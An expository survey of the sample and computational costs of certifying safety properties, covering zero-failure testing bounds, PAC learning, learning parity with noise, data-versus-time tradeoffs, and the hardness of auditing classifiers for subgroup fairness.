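# Statistical and computational hardness in learning and certifying safety properties

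## What it costs to certify a safety property

A safety property is a precise statement about a system's behaviour that somebody wants to show is true, such as "This flight computer never commands a dive below 500 feet" or "This chatbot leaks a customer's address in fewer than one conversation in a million." Showing that such a statement is true can require observations (runs of the system or records of what it did) and computing time to search for a case where the statement fails. Some properties need only a few thousand observations but a search that no computer on Earth could finish, while others need little computation but observations that would take a million years to collect.

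Statisticians and reliability engineers have mostly studied how many observations a task requires, and complexity theorists how much computing time. Computational learning theory, a branch of computer science that dates from the 1980s, studies both together. The *sample complexity* of a task is the number of observations that suffices when computing time is unlimited. Its *computational complexity* is the computing time it needs, as a function of the size of the problem. Tramèr (2022) points out in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that many classical theorems concern only sample complexity and place no limit on computing time. A test based on such a theorem may therefore take too long to run.

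### Rates and universal claims

A *violation* is an input, or a group of inputs, on which a safety property fails. The claim about the chatbot is a *rate property* because it bounds how often violations occur when inputs are drawn from a stated distribution. The claim about the flight computer is a *universal property* because it allows no violations in a stated set of inputs or groups.

People argue for universal properties and rate properties in different ways, even though a universal property can look like a rate property with the rate set to zero. Bertolino and Strigini, writing about critical software, describe a "statistical" position, which demands inference from realistic testing, and a "perfectionist" position, which demands convincing evidence that the program has no defects. The two camps write requirements that nobody can compare directly.

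Whether a tester needs a guarantee about average behaviour or about every possible input depends largely on who chooses the inputs. Ordinary customers' questions can be treated roughly as samples from a distribution, but attackers may deliberately pick inputs that cause violations. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that arguments about average behaviour give no high assurance if an attacker can force a model into rare, unsafe states. Even a violation rate of one in a billion offers little protection against an attacker who knows an input that causes a violation.

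To *certify* a safety property is to establish that it holds, with a stated bound on the chance of being wrong. Regulators use the word more broadly. In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) define it as a procedure in which a third party gives written assurance that a product meets its requirements. They knew of no such procedure for machine-learning software at the time. The narrower sense does not require a third party.

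### How far clean tests go

Suppose a system violates the property on each test with probability p, independently of the other tests. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A tester who has seen n clean tests wants to rule out every p so large that such a run would be a fluke. The usual line for a fluke is 5%:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≤ ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. The condition becomes, near enough,

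n ≥ 3/p

If 3,000 tests produce no violations, we can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below 1 in 1,000. For a rate below 1 in a million, we need 3 million tests without a violation. Statisticians call this zero-failure bound the rule of three. Certifying a rate below p takes 3/p tests at 95% confidence and 4.6/p at 99%. In general, it takes ln(1/δ)/p tests, where δ is the chance of being wrong. Raising the confidence therefore adds relatively few tests, but lowering the rate by a factor of ten requires ten times as many.

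The 5% is the chance that a system with violation rate p would pass all the tests. The chance that the tested system has a violation rate of p or worse is different, because it also depends on how common bad systems are.

The derivation also assumes that the tests come from the distribution named in the property and that the tester recognizes a violation when one occurs. Medical researchers use the same bound for side effects that no trial participant had, and they worry a good deal about the second assumption. When a study reports zero events, the methods guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers to ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the investigators studied, and for how long.

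For very low failure rates, the bound requires an impractical amount of testing. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers aircraft control at NASA, where the software must fail with probability at most 10^−9 in a ten-hour flight, or about once in 10^10 hours. At that rate, a single copy on a test bench would take more than a million years on average to fail once, and 10,000 copies running in parallel would take 114 years. For 95% confidence, the zero-failure bound requires three times as much testing, all without a failure.

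Repairing the program after each failure does not make the method practical. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend from an experimental program whose failure rate had dropped with each repair. The program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. The one exception they found is software that runs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If it handles one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to about 16 months, but few flight computers work this way.

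Clean tests can support a universal property if the tester also knows something about how faulty programs behave. Bertolino and Strigini, in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, study "testability", roughly the probability t that a test makes a faulty program fail. If the tester starts out thinking the program is equally likely to be perfect or faulty, then after n clean tests Bayes' rule gives a probability of 1/(1 + (1 − t)^n) that it is perfect. With t = 1/1,000 and n = 3,000, this is about 95%. With t very close to zero, it stays near 50% for any practical number of tests. The tester therefore needs to know t, which nobody does for a program with one well-hidden fault.

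### One sample, many questions

Testers usually want to know more than one rate. An auditor of a speech recogniser may want its error rate for women, for people over sixty, for women over sixty with a Scottish accent, and for many other groups. The auditor can estimate all of these rates from one sample, since collecting a fresh sample for each group would be impractical.

Let G be a finite family of tests, each a yes-or-no question the auditor can ask about every observation, such as "is the speaker over sixty, and did the system mishear?" Each question has a true rate of "yes" under the distribution and an observed rate in the sample. The auditor wants all the observed rates to be within ε of their true rates simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − δ. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) derives this guarantee in two steps.

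For a single question fixed in advance, a standard result known as Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that n independent observations give a rate more than ε away from the truth. That chance is at most 2exp(−2nε²). For the whole family, the chance that *any* question goes wrong is no larger than the sum of the separate chances, which is 2|G|exp(−2nε²), where |G| is the number of questions. Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives

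n = ln(2|G|/δ)/(2ε²)

The required sample grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions in the family. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, an auditor needs about 18,400 observations to answer one question, 53,000 for a thousand questions, and 87,500 for a million. A family of 2^100 questions, one for every subset of a hundred yes-or-no attributes, requires about 365,000. Improving accuracy increases the sample faster than adding questions does, since halving ε quadruples it. This bound has ε² where the zero-failure bound has p, because the auditor has to measure rates that may lie anywhere between 0 and 1, whereas a run with no failures only has to rule out a high rate.

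The 365,000 observations are enough to answer each of the 2^100 questions accurately, but a computer that evaluated a billion questions a second would need 40 trillion years to go through them. Auditing a classifier over exponentially many groups is therefore difficult because it requires finding the worst-treated group without checking every group, and whether that is possible depends on the structure of the family of groups.

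### Learning from examples

Learning theory rests on the same counting. In its founding paper, *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), Valiant asked which concepts a program can learn from examples in a feasible number of steps. One lemma concerns an urn that holds marbles of S types in unknown proportions. Valiant shows that 2h(S + ln h) draws are enough to ensure, with probability at least 1 − 1/h, that the types still unseen make up less than a fraction 1/h of the urn. For ten types and h = 100, that is about 2,900 draws. If each type is a kind of failure, a tester who has drawn that many can be confident that the unseen kinds are rare taken together, but still doesn't know what they are.

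Valiant's model of learning is now called PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct". One function from a class H of candidates labels the examples. The learning algorithm receives random labeled examples from a distribution it has no prior knowledge of. With probability at least 1 − δ ("probably"), it must output a function that errs on at most a fraction ε of new examples from that distribution ("approximately correct").

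For a finite class H, the zero-failure bound extends to learning by a union bound. A candidate with error above ε agrees with all n random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is less than e^(−εn). Summing over the class, the chance that any such candidate survives is at most |H|e^(−εn), which falls to δ once n reaches ln(|H|/δ)/ε. With that many examples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every candidate that fits them all has error at most ε.

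Even with enough data, finding a function that fits it may take too much computation. Valiant's definition requires the learner to finish in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size), whereas Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David treat data and computing time separately and call a class learnable however long the learner takes. Valiant gives the example of a cipher. With a 128-bit key, it is a class of 2^128 functions, one for each key, and with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 the formula gives a sufficient sample of only about 9,200 input-output pairs. Yet if the cipher is secure, nobody can work out the function from those pairs in feasible time, even if they chose the inputs. This is a *statistical-computational gap*, a range in which the data determine the answer but no known fast algorithm finds it.

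It is a strong assumption that some function in the class fits perfectly. *Agnostic learning*, which Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David credit to Haussler in 1992, drops it. The learner must find a function whose error is within ε of the lowest in the class, however high that is. The uniform bound guarantees this. If every function's error on the sample is within ε/2 of its true error, then the function with the lowest sample error has a true error within ε of the lowest in the class, and 2ln(2|H|/δ)/ε² examples are enough.

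Dropping the assumption that some rule fits the data perfectly requires only modestly more observations, but it can require far more computation. Suppose the unknown rule is a conjunction, such as "the alarm sounds when x1 is on and x4 is off". If the data fit perfectly, the learner can list all possible conditions and, in one pass through the data, strike out each one that fails on an example where the alarm sounded. If a few labels are wrong, a single example is no longer enough to rule out a condition, and no known fast algorithm always finds the conjunction that makes the fewest mistakes.

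Many useful classes are infinite, so ln|H| can't measure their size. The *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is used instead. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, the class of rules that label numbers "yes" above some threshold and "no" below it has VC dimension 1, although it contains infinitely many rules. A single point can get either label, depending on the threshold, but no threshold gives "yes" to the smaller of two points and "no" to the larger. The number of examples that agnostic learning needs grows in proportion to (VC dimension + ln(1/δ))/ε². Like the bound based on ln|H|, this one covers only the number of examples, not computing time.

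### Finding a violation and ruling one out

Complexity theorists sort yes-or-no questions by how hard they are to answer and how hard an answer is to check. The class P contains the questions that some algorithm answers in polynomial time. NP contains those where every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, and coNP contains those where every "no" has such a proof.

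If a program runs quickly on every input, deciding whether it violates a safety property on some string of a given length is in NP, because a violating string is a short proof that anyone can check by running the program on it. Certifying the property requires showing that no such string exists, which has no obvious short proof. A search that finds no violation proves this only if it is exhaustive, and even then a long search doesn't give others a proof they can check quickly.

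*Refutation* means proving that no solution or violation exists, as opposed to finding one. Most complexity theorists believe that NP and coNP differ. If they are right, then whatever proof format is used, some violation-free programs will have no short proof that they are violation-free.

Universal properties may still be certifiable in practice, because hardness results of this type concern the worst case. If P and NP differ, no algorithm is fast on *every* program of every size, but a particular program may be easy to verify. Chip designers routinely solve instances of NP-complete problems with software that would be impractically slow on inputs built to defeat it. Engineers can also design a system so that a proof is easy to find. However, some problems are hard even on typical random instances. Cryptography depends on such problems, and learning a parity rule from noisy labels appears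 to be one. A tester cannot determine from a worst-case theorem alone which of these situations applies.

### A program with one bad input

In a toy example, a program reads a 128-bit string and behaves properly on every string except one. There are 2^128 strings, or about 3.4 × 10^38, so under the uniform distribution the violation rate is about 3 in 10^39.

Any rate property of practical interest can be certified quickly in this case. Three thousand random tests will almost certainly find no failures, which supports a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, and the true rate will be far lower. The case is also easy in learning theory. An exercise in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David considers the class of functions that answer "no" everywhere, or everywhere except at one point. This class is PAC learnable because the learner can output "no" everywhere until an exception appears in the data, and an exception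 too rare to appear adds almost nothing to the error.

The universal property "no string causes misbehaviour" is still false, but a million random tests would find the bad string with a probability of only about 3 in 10^33. Valiant similarly noted that, without typical examples, finding a concept that is true of one fully specified input takes an exponential search or a more powerful source of answers.

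How hard the string is to find depends on what the tester can see. With *black-box access*, the tester sees only inputs and outputs, so each clean run eliminates exactly one string, however cleverly the tester chose it. Unlimited computing power would not help, because only more runs can provide the missing information.

With *white-box access* the tester sees the program's code or, for a neural network, its weights. If the code compares the input with a string written out in full, anyone who reads that line has found the violation. But the programmer may have stored only the string's hash, computed with a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any input into 256 bits and which nobody knows how to invert. The program then hashes each input and misbehaves when the result matches the stored hash, so a tester can read all the code and still not know the string.

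A second programmer could write the same code but store 256 random bits in place of the fingerprint. Almost certainly, none of the 2^128 possible inputs hashes to those bits, so the second program satisfies the universal property and the first does not. No known method tells the two apart in feasible time. Whoever chose the bad string can prove that the first program violates the property by running it once on that string, but no one has a comparable way to prove that the second program satisfies it.

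The difficulty of certification depends on the form of the questions as well as their number. Valiant mentions an oracle (an imagined source of correct answers) that takes a partly specified input and reports whether at least one way of filling in the rest makes the concept true. A tester with such an oracle can find the bad string in 128 questions, one per bit. The tester asks whether a violation begins with 0, which settles the first bit, then fixes that bit and asks about the second, and so on. A black-box tester has no such oracle. A white-box tester could in principle compute the oracle's answers from the code, but nobody can do that computation for the hashed program.

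### What counts as a sample

Access to the weights therefore changes whether a tester needs new observations or only computation. For a tester who can only query the model, each run is an observation, and the bounds above give the number of runs a claim requires. For a tester who holds the weights, the output is already fixed by the weights, the input and any random seed, so running the model adds no information that the tester did not have in some form. In principle, this tester needs only computation. Tramèr notes, for example, that one can always certify inefficiently that an image classifier gives the same answer under any small change to a picture, by trying every point within the allowed distance.

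A tester who has the model's weights may still need data. A rate property depends on an input distribution, and if that distribution is whatever customers type next year, the tester can't determine it from the weights and has to collect inputs from the world. If the distribution is fully specified, such as uniformly random strings, a computer with enough time could calculate the violation rate exactly by running the model on every string. Sampling random strings then saves computing time but introduces a margin of error.

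## Learning a parity rule from noisy labels

A parity is a rule that labels a string of d bits using a fixed set of positions. The label is 1 if an odd number of those positions hold a 1, and 0 otherwise. For example, if d is 5 and the positions are the first, second and fourth, the string 11010 gets the label 1 because all three positions hold a 1. There are 2^d parities, one for each set of positions.

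A learner receives uniformly random strings with their labels and has to work out which positions determine the labels. In *learning parity with noise*, each label is independently wrong with some probability η below one half. This is the standard example of a statistical-computational gap. Valiant's cipher was another example, but cryptographers design ciphers to resist analysis, whereas anyone can apply a parity rule by counting the ones in the relevant positions.

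### Solving for the rule

Let c_i be 1 if position i counts and 0 if it doesn't. The correct label of a string x is then

c_1x_1 + c_2x_2 + … + c_dx_d (mod 2)

where "mod 2" means that only the oddness or evenness of the sum matters. Each labeled string is therefore a linear equation in d unknowns. If all the labels are right, slightly more than d random equations almost always have a single solution. Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method of adding equations together to cancel one unknown at a time, finds it in about d³ steps. For d = 200 that is eight million steps, which a laptop finishes in a fraction of a second.

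Wrong labels ruin elimination because adding equations also adds their errors. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman prove in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (2003) that the sum of s noisy labels is correct with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2η)^s. When 10% of labels are wrong (η = 0.1), a sum of two labels is right 82% of the time and a sum of 16 labels is right 51.4% of the time. Elimination with 200 unknowns typically adds up about a hundred equations, which reduces the advantage over a coin flip to about one in ten billion.

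The data still determine the answer. The right parity disagrees with about 10% of the labels. Every other parity disagrees with about half of them, because two different parities give different answers on exactly half of all strings, and independent noise doesn't change that. To tell the right parity from the rest, it is enough to know every parity's disagreement rate to within 0.2. The bound for many questions asked of one sample, with 2^200 questions, ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, gives

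n = ln(2 · 2^200/0.05)/(2 · 0.2²) ≈ 142/0.08 ≈ 1,800

With 1,800 labeled strings, we can be 95% confident that the parity with the fewest disagreements is the right one. Finding it by trying all 2^200 parities, at a billion per second, would take about 5 × 10^43 years. The learner also cannot approach the answer gradually, because a candidate with 199 positions right and one wrong disagrees with about half of the labels, just as a random candidate does.

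Guessing a set of correct labels is much faster than trying every parity. The learner picks 200 independent equations from the sample, solves them by elimination as if all 200 labels were right, and tests the solution on the remaining data. The labels are all right with probability 0.9^200, so this takes about 1.4 billion tries, which an ordinary computer could do in days. The instance with d = 200 and η = 0.1 is therefore not hard in practice. But the number of tries grows exponentially with d, while the required sample size grows only in proportion to d. With d = 1,000, about 8,700 samples determine the parity, but the guessing method needs about 6 × 10^45 tries.

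Checking a proposed parity is easy at any size. One test draws 40 fresh samples and accepts the proposal if it disagrees with at most 12 of the labels. The right parity should disagree with about four labels and fails roughly once in 10,000 tests, while a wrong one should disagree with about 20 and passes less than once in a hundred. The samples must be fresh because someone who tried a billion candidates on the same 40 labels would find millions that passed.

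### The best known algorithms

Blum and colleagues' algorithm adds up far fewer equations than elimination does, but it needs far more samples. It cuts each string into blocks and groups the samples by the contents of their last block. In each group, it picks one sample and adds it to the others, which makes the last block of every sum all zeros. It repeats this with the next block, and so on, until only the first block is left. With a blocks, each remaining string is the sum of 2^(a−1) original samples, and there is a good chance that one of them is 100…0. The correct label of that string is c_1, the first unknown. Its noisy label is right slightly more often than wrong, so the algorithm repeats the process with new samples and takes a majority vote. It finds the other unknowns in the same way.

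With about ½ log d blocks, both the running time and the number of samples are 2^O(d/log d), where O(·) hides a constant factor. This grows only slightly more slowly than 2^d. If we cut 200 bits into five blocks of 40, each attempt starts with about 5.5 trillion samples and yields a label that is right 51.4% of the time, so the vote needs thousands of attempts. Guessing clean equations takes far less work at this size, and the block method is more efficient only for larger d.

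Lyubashevsky reduced the number of samples in 2005. As Kothari, Lin and Manohar (2026) explain in *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time*, his algorithm starts with d^(1+γ) samples, for any small constant γ, and sums small random groups of them to make a much larger set of synthetic samples. It then runs the block method on the synthetic samples, and the running time rises to 2^O(d/log log d).

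Kothari and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that these two algorithms were still the state of the art after more than twenty years. They give an algorithm with similar resource requirements for refutation, which here means proving that no parity fits the labels much better than chance.

Researchers have made more progress on variants. If the noise rate shrinks in proportion to (log d)/d as d grows, guessing clean equations takes only polynomial time. *Decoding Balanced Linear Codes With Preprocessing* (Vasudevan et al., 2025) raises the tolerable rate to the order of (log d)²/d for most sets of strings, but requires unlimited computation on the strings beforehand, without seeing the labels. Neither method comes close to handling a constant noise rate of 10%.

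### A filter for unsafe requests

Suppose a company wants to train a filter that separates safe requests from unsafe ones. It describes each request by 1,000 yes-or-no features, and its reviewers mislabel one request in ten. If the true boundary were a parity and the features behaved like random bits, 8,700 labeled requests would determine a perfect filter, but nobody would know how to compute it. Training would produce a filter no better than a coin flip. The company could detect the filter's failure with a few dozen fresh labels, but it couldn't conclude that the labels were meaningless or that no good filter existed.

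If someone who knew the rule handed the company the right filter, the company could use the same few dozen labels to confirm that it was far better than chance. If the filter then made no mistakes on a few thousand correctly labeled requests, that would certify a low error rate. Certifying a rate property of the filter therefore takes much less computation than finding the filter.

A parity would be a strange definition of "unsafe", because changing any one relevant feature always flips the label. Real boundaries between safe and unsafe probably have more structure that a learning algorithm can exploit.

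### Why people believe the problem is hard

Nobody has proved that noisy parity is hard, and a proof would also show that P does not equal NP. If the two were equal, a fast algorithm could answer questions such as "is there a parity that starts with c_1 = 1 and disagrees with at most 30% of these labels?", and could use the answers to find the rule one position at a time. The evidence for hardness is therefore indirect. In *Computational Complexity of Statistical Inference*, Bresler, Hopkins and colleagues describe three approaches to problems of this kind: proofs that restricted types of algorithm fail, reductions from other problems, and studies of the "energy landscape", which is how the error changes as a step-by-step search moves from one candidate rule to another. For parity, all the wrong rules have about the same error, and only the right rule has a lower one.

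The best-known restricted type is Kearns's *statistical query model*. The learner asks how often some property holds, such as "the first bit is 1 and the label is 1", and receives an answer accurate to within a tolerance τ. It never sees individual examples. About 1/τ² samples are enough to simulate such an answer. The model covers a lot of practical machine learning. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, give as examples logistic regression, support vector machines and stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks.

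No algorithm in this model can learn parities efficiently. On random strings, any two different parities agree exactly half the time, so they are uncorrelated. A single query can therefore distinguish only a few of them from the rest. The same answer is within the tolerance for all the others, so it doesn't help tell them apart. Blum and colleagues cite a theorem that if a class contains D nearly uncorrelated functions, a learner that does even slightly better than chance needs at least ½D^(1/3) queries, or a tolerance as fine as one over that number. For 200-bit parities, the number is about 6 × 10^19. The theorem doesn't rely on any unproven assumption.

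The theorem applies equally to parities *without* noise, which Gaussian elimination solves in a fraction of a second. It doesn't cover elimination, which manipulates individual examples instead of measuring frequencies. It doesn't cover the block method either. When the parity depends only on roughly the first log d · log log d bits, Blum and colleagues' block method can learn it from noisy labels in polynomial time, which no statistical query algorithm can do. For parity, the theorem is therefore weak evidence of hardness in general, but good evidence that the usual training methods will fail. Hardness in the statistical query model is stronger evidence of general hardness for other problems. In 2018, Bubeck and colleagues knew of no problem with exponential hardness in this model and a polynomial-time solution, apart from those that involve linear equations over finite fields.

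A reduction from problem A to problem B turns any fast algorithm for B into one for A, so if A is hard, B is too. In most reductions involving noisy parity, it is problem A. Cryptographers have built pseudorandom generators, encryption and message authentication that are secure if noisy parity is hard. A fast algorithm for noisy parity would break all of them, which gives people a reason to look for one but doesn't show that none exists.

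For evidence that noisy parity is hard, we need a reduction *to* it from a problem already believed to be hard. Learning with Errors, a relative of noisy parity that works modulo a larger number, has such reductions from worst-case problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). The evidence for noisy parity is weaker. In *Worst-Case Hardness for LPN and Cryptographic Hashing via Code Smoothing*, Brakerski, Lyubashevsky and colleagues gave the first reduction to it from a worst-case problem, that of correcting errors in a code. But that problem is only mildly hard, and the reduction applies only when almost half the labels are wrong, so it provides no evidence of hardness when one label in ten is wrong.

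Researchers therefore believe the problem is hard at a constant noise rate mainly because attempts to find an efficient algorithm have failed. Cryptographers have relied on this assumption since the 1990s, and many capable people have wanted to break it.

### Proper and improper learning

Some learning problems are hard only because the learner must answer in a particular form. A *proper* learner must output a rule from the class it is learning, while an *improper* learner may output any rule that a computer can evaluate quickly.

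The classic example is the class of 3-term disjunctive normal form (DNF) formulas. Such a formula might flag a request if it satisfies every condition on at least one of three lists. Pitt and Valiant showed in *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* that small classes of this kind have no fast proper learner unless every problem in NP has a fast randomized algorithm. Finding three lists that fit the data is computationally hard even when every label is correct.

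*Using More Data to Speed-up Training Time* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Tromer, 2012) explains how an improper learner avoids the search. Joining one condition from each of the three lists with "or" gives a triple. A request satisfies the formula exactly when it satisfies every triple formed this way, so the formula is equivalent to a conjunction of triples. The learner treats each possible triple as a new feature and applies the one-pass method for learning conjunctions.

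This takes polynomial time but needs more data. With 200 features, an error of at most 1% and 95% confidence, the bound for finite classes gives about 66,000 examples for learning a 3-term DNF formula. For conjunctions of the roughly 10.7 million triples, the same bound gives about 740 million. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues caution that both figures are only upper bounds. Perhaps some fast improper learner needs far fewer examples.

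Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) note in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* that many hardness results for proper learning concern problems that improper learners can solve efficiently. Anyone who reads that a class of safety rules is "hard to learn" should therefore check which kind of learner the theorem covers.

Noisy parity doesn't get easier if the learner can output any program instead of a parity rule. Suppose a fast learner produced a program that predicted the correct label for 90% of strings. We could take a random string, flip its bit in position i, and compare the program's predictions for the two strings. Both predictions are correct at least 80% of the time, and when they are, they differ exactly if position i is part of the parity rule. A majority vote over a few dozen random strings is enough to decide each position, so we could quickly recover the parity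 rule from the program.

### Trading data for time

The block method and the DNF trick both save time by using more data than is strictly needed to find the answer. For these two problems, nobody has proved that a fast algorithm needs the extra data. In *Computational Sample Complexity*, Decatur, Goldreich and Ron (1997) proved that it does for some classes they constructed, assuming that one-way functions exist (functions easy to compute but hard to invert). They defined the *computational sample complexity* of a class as the number of examples a polynomial-time learner needs. For practically any polynomial factor, they built a class in which this number exceeds the ordinary sample complexity by that factor.

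Servedio's *Computational sample complexity and attribute-efficient learning* (1998) obtains such gaps for decision lists, which are very simple rules of the form "if this, answer that; otherwise, go on to the next test". Each rule in his class has a secret key. A useful example contains the whole key in encrypted form, and its label reveals one bit of an encoding of the key. A learner with unlimited time can break the encryption, so it needs only about 1/ε examples to reach an error of ε. A fast learner can't, so it has to collect the bits of the encoding from the labels one by one, which takes almost n/ε examples for inputs of n bits.

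Both constructions assume that some rule in the class fits the data perfectly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used parities to prove a trade-off for agnostic learning, which drops this assumption. Each example contains a random string r and an encrypted secret s, and the label is the parity of r at the positions that s specifies. About 1/ε² examples are enough for a learner that can run for on the order of 2^n steps to decrypt the most common s. With about n/ε² examples, a fast learner can leave s encrypted. It collects the examples that share the most common s and, as in noiseless elimination, predicts the label of a new string by writing it as a sum of strings it has already seen. If the encryption is secure, no polynomial-time learner can succeed with only about log n examples.

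Blanc and colleagues replaced the cryptographic assumptions with assumptions about NP-complete problems. Their class has VC dimension 1, and a learner with exponential time needs only a few examples. Each useful example contains a logical formula and one bit of an encoded solution to it, so a learner can either solve the formula or collect examples until it has enough bits to recover the solution. If solving such formulas takes exponential time even for randomized algorithms, then learning from fewer than some fixed fraction of n examples also takes exponential time. With a constant factor more examples, learning takes linear time.

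All of these classes have a secret built into them, unlike most practical problems. *More data speeds up training time in learning halfspaces over sparse vectors* (2013) studies a more natural class, in which a weighted sum of features decides the label and only a few features are present in each example. With at most three present, the paper's efficient algorithm uses on the order of n²/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors. Collecting more labels may therefore help a company whose filter fails to train. But if the boundary is a noisy parity, no known algorithm runs in polynomial time on any amount of data.

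## Auditing a classifier over exponentially many groups

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) shows how a classifier can look fair on each attribute but be unfair on their combinations. In its example, half the population is black and half is white, half are men and half are women, and race and gender are independent. The classifier accepts all black men and white women and rejects all black women and white men. It therefore accepts half of each race and half of each gender, so an auditor who compares acceptance rates by race and then by gender finds no difference.

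The classifier is a parity rule on two bits, so neither bit alone predicts its decisions. With noisy parity, finding the rule was hard but checking a proposed rule was easy. Here the auditor already has the classifier, but auditing it can still be hard.

This problem came up in court in *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, which Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024) discuss in *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness*. Five black women sued over the company's seniority system, but the court would not let them sue specifically as black women, and the judge worried about a proliferation of protected classes. Each new yes-or-no attribute at least doubles the number of possible classes.

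An auditor can't demand equal treatment for every conceivable group because, as Kearns and colleagues point out, any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of people it misclassifies. The auditor therefore has to choose a family of groups in advance, such as all groups defined by combinations of protected attributes.

### Measuring unfairness

Let G be the family of groups. For a group g, let α be the share of the population that belongs to g, and let β be the difference between the acceptance rate in g and the overall acceptance rate, ignoring the sign. The statistical-parity condition of Kearns and colleagues is

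α · β ≤ γ for every group g in G

where γ is the unfairness that the auditor will tolerate. Black women in the example make up a quarter of the population and have an acceptance rate 0.5 below the overall rate, so their unfairness is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The condition is a universal property, since no group may violate it, but whether a particular group violates it depends only on rates. A sample can therefore settle it.

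The condition includes the weight α because three members in the sample are too few to estimate a group's acceptance rate reliably. But the weight also weakens the condition for small groups. If a classifier accepts half of the population but rejects everyone in a group that makes up 1% of it, that group's unfairness is only 0.005. With γ = 0.05 and an overall acceptance rate of one half, no group smaller than a tenth of the population can violate the condition, however badly the classifier treats it. An auditor who wants to protect smaller groups has to lower γ and collect more data.

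Kearns and colleagues define a second version for false positives, people the classifier wrongly labels positive. In this version, α is the share of the population that is both in the group and truly negative, and β is the difference in false positive rates.

### Forty attributes

Suppose there are 40 yes-or-no attributes, and each subset of them defines the group of people who have every attribute in that subset. That makes 2^40 groups, or about 1.1 trillion.

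If the auditor knows the overall acceptance rate b, one average per group gives its unfairness. Each accepted member counts as 1 − b, each rejected member as −b, and everyone else as 0. The average of these numbers over the population, without its sign, is exactly α · β. The numbers span a range of 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies just as it does to a yes-or-no question. With an error of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the uniform bound gives

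n = ln(2 · 2^40/0.05)/(2 · 0.05²) ≈ 31.4/0.005 ≈ 6,300

About 6,300 records are enough to estimate the unfairness of all 1.1 trillion groups at once. For d attributes and an error of ε, the number of records needed grows in proportion to d/ε², which Kearns and colleagues call "not a large obstacle".

Checking the groups one by one takes about 10^12 passes over those records. At a billion records per second, that would take one machine 80 days, which is slow but possible. With 60 attributes, the sample grows to only about 9,100 records, but checking every group at the same speed would take 330,000 years.

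The weighting by size sometimes allows a shortcut. Adding an attribute to a group's definition can only shrink the group, so once a group is too small to violate the condition, the auditor can skip all of its subdivisions. Suppose γ = 0.05, the classifier accepts half of the population, and the 40 attributes are independent coin flips. Then only the 10,700 groups defined by one, two or three attributes are large enough to violate the condition. But if 90% of people have each attribute, groups defined by up to 21 attributes are large enough, and about 750 billion groups remain.

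### Auditing as a learning problem

An auditor can search the groups without listing them by treating the classifier's decisions as labels and trying to predict them from the protected attributes alone. If the attributes predict the decisions, some group gets different treatment.

The connection is exact when the classifier accepts half of the population. Take a group with share α and acceptance rate ½ + s, where s may be negative, and guess "accepted" for its members and "rejected" for everyone else. The guess is right for the accepted members, who make up α(½ + s) of the population. The accepted people outside the group make up ½ − α(½ + s), so the guess is right for the other 1 − α − ½ + α(½ + s) outside it. Adding the two shares gives an accuracy of

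½ + 2αs

If s is negative, the opposite guess has accuracy ½ + 2α|s|. A group's unfairness is therefore half the amount by which the better guess's accuracy exceeds that of a coin flip. In the race and gender example, guessing "rejected" for black women and "accepted" for everyone else is right 75% of the time, which is ½ + 2 × 0.125.

Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing is equivalent to *weak agnostic learning* if the complement of every group in the family is also in the family. In weak agnostic learning, the learner only has to find a rule somewhat better than chance. If some function in the class has an error of at most ½ − ε, the learner must find one with an error of at most ½ − ε′, where ε′ may be smaller than ε.

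We can turn a learner into an auditor by giving it the protected attributes as inputs and the classifier's decisions as labels. If some group has unfairness γ, that group or its complement predicts the decisions with accuracy at least ½ + γ. The learner must then return a function with accuracy at least ½ + γ − ε, for a small ε. That function or its complement is a group with unfairness at least (γ − ε)/2, and the auditor reports it. If the learner finds nothing better than chance, the auditor reports that the classifier is fair.

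A fast auditor would give us a fast weak agnostic learner. We start with labeled examples and treat the labels as a classifier's decisions. If a function in G has error at most ½ − γ, some group has unfairness at least γ/2. The auditor then returns a group with unfairness at least γ/2 − ε, and membership in that group or its complement predicts the labels with accuracy at least ½ + γ/2 − ε.

The same proof covers false positives if we keep only the people who are truly negative. But the proof requires a base rate of one half, and few lenders accept exactly half of their applicants. Hsu and colleagues avoid this requirement by comparing only groups of the same size. Among those groups, the one with the highest or lowest prediction accuracy is the most unfair, whatever the base rate. Their auditor runs a learner on a series of group sizes and keeps the most unfair group it finds.

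### Which families are hard to audit

An efficient auditing algorithm would also give an efficient algorithm for weak agnostic learning, so every hardness result for weak agnostic learning also applies to auditing. Kearns and colleagues use such results for conjunctions of attributes, halfspaces (groups of people whose weighted sum of attributes exceeds a threshold) and thresholds on low-degree polynomials. For each family, under standard complexity assumptions, there are populations on which no polynomial-time algorithm solves the auditing problem.

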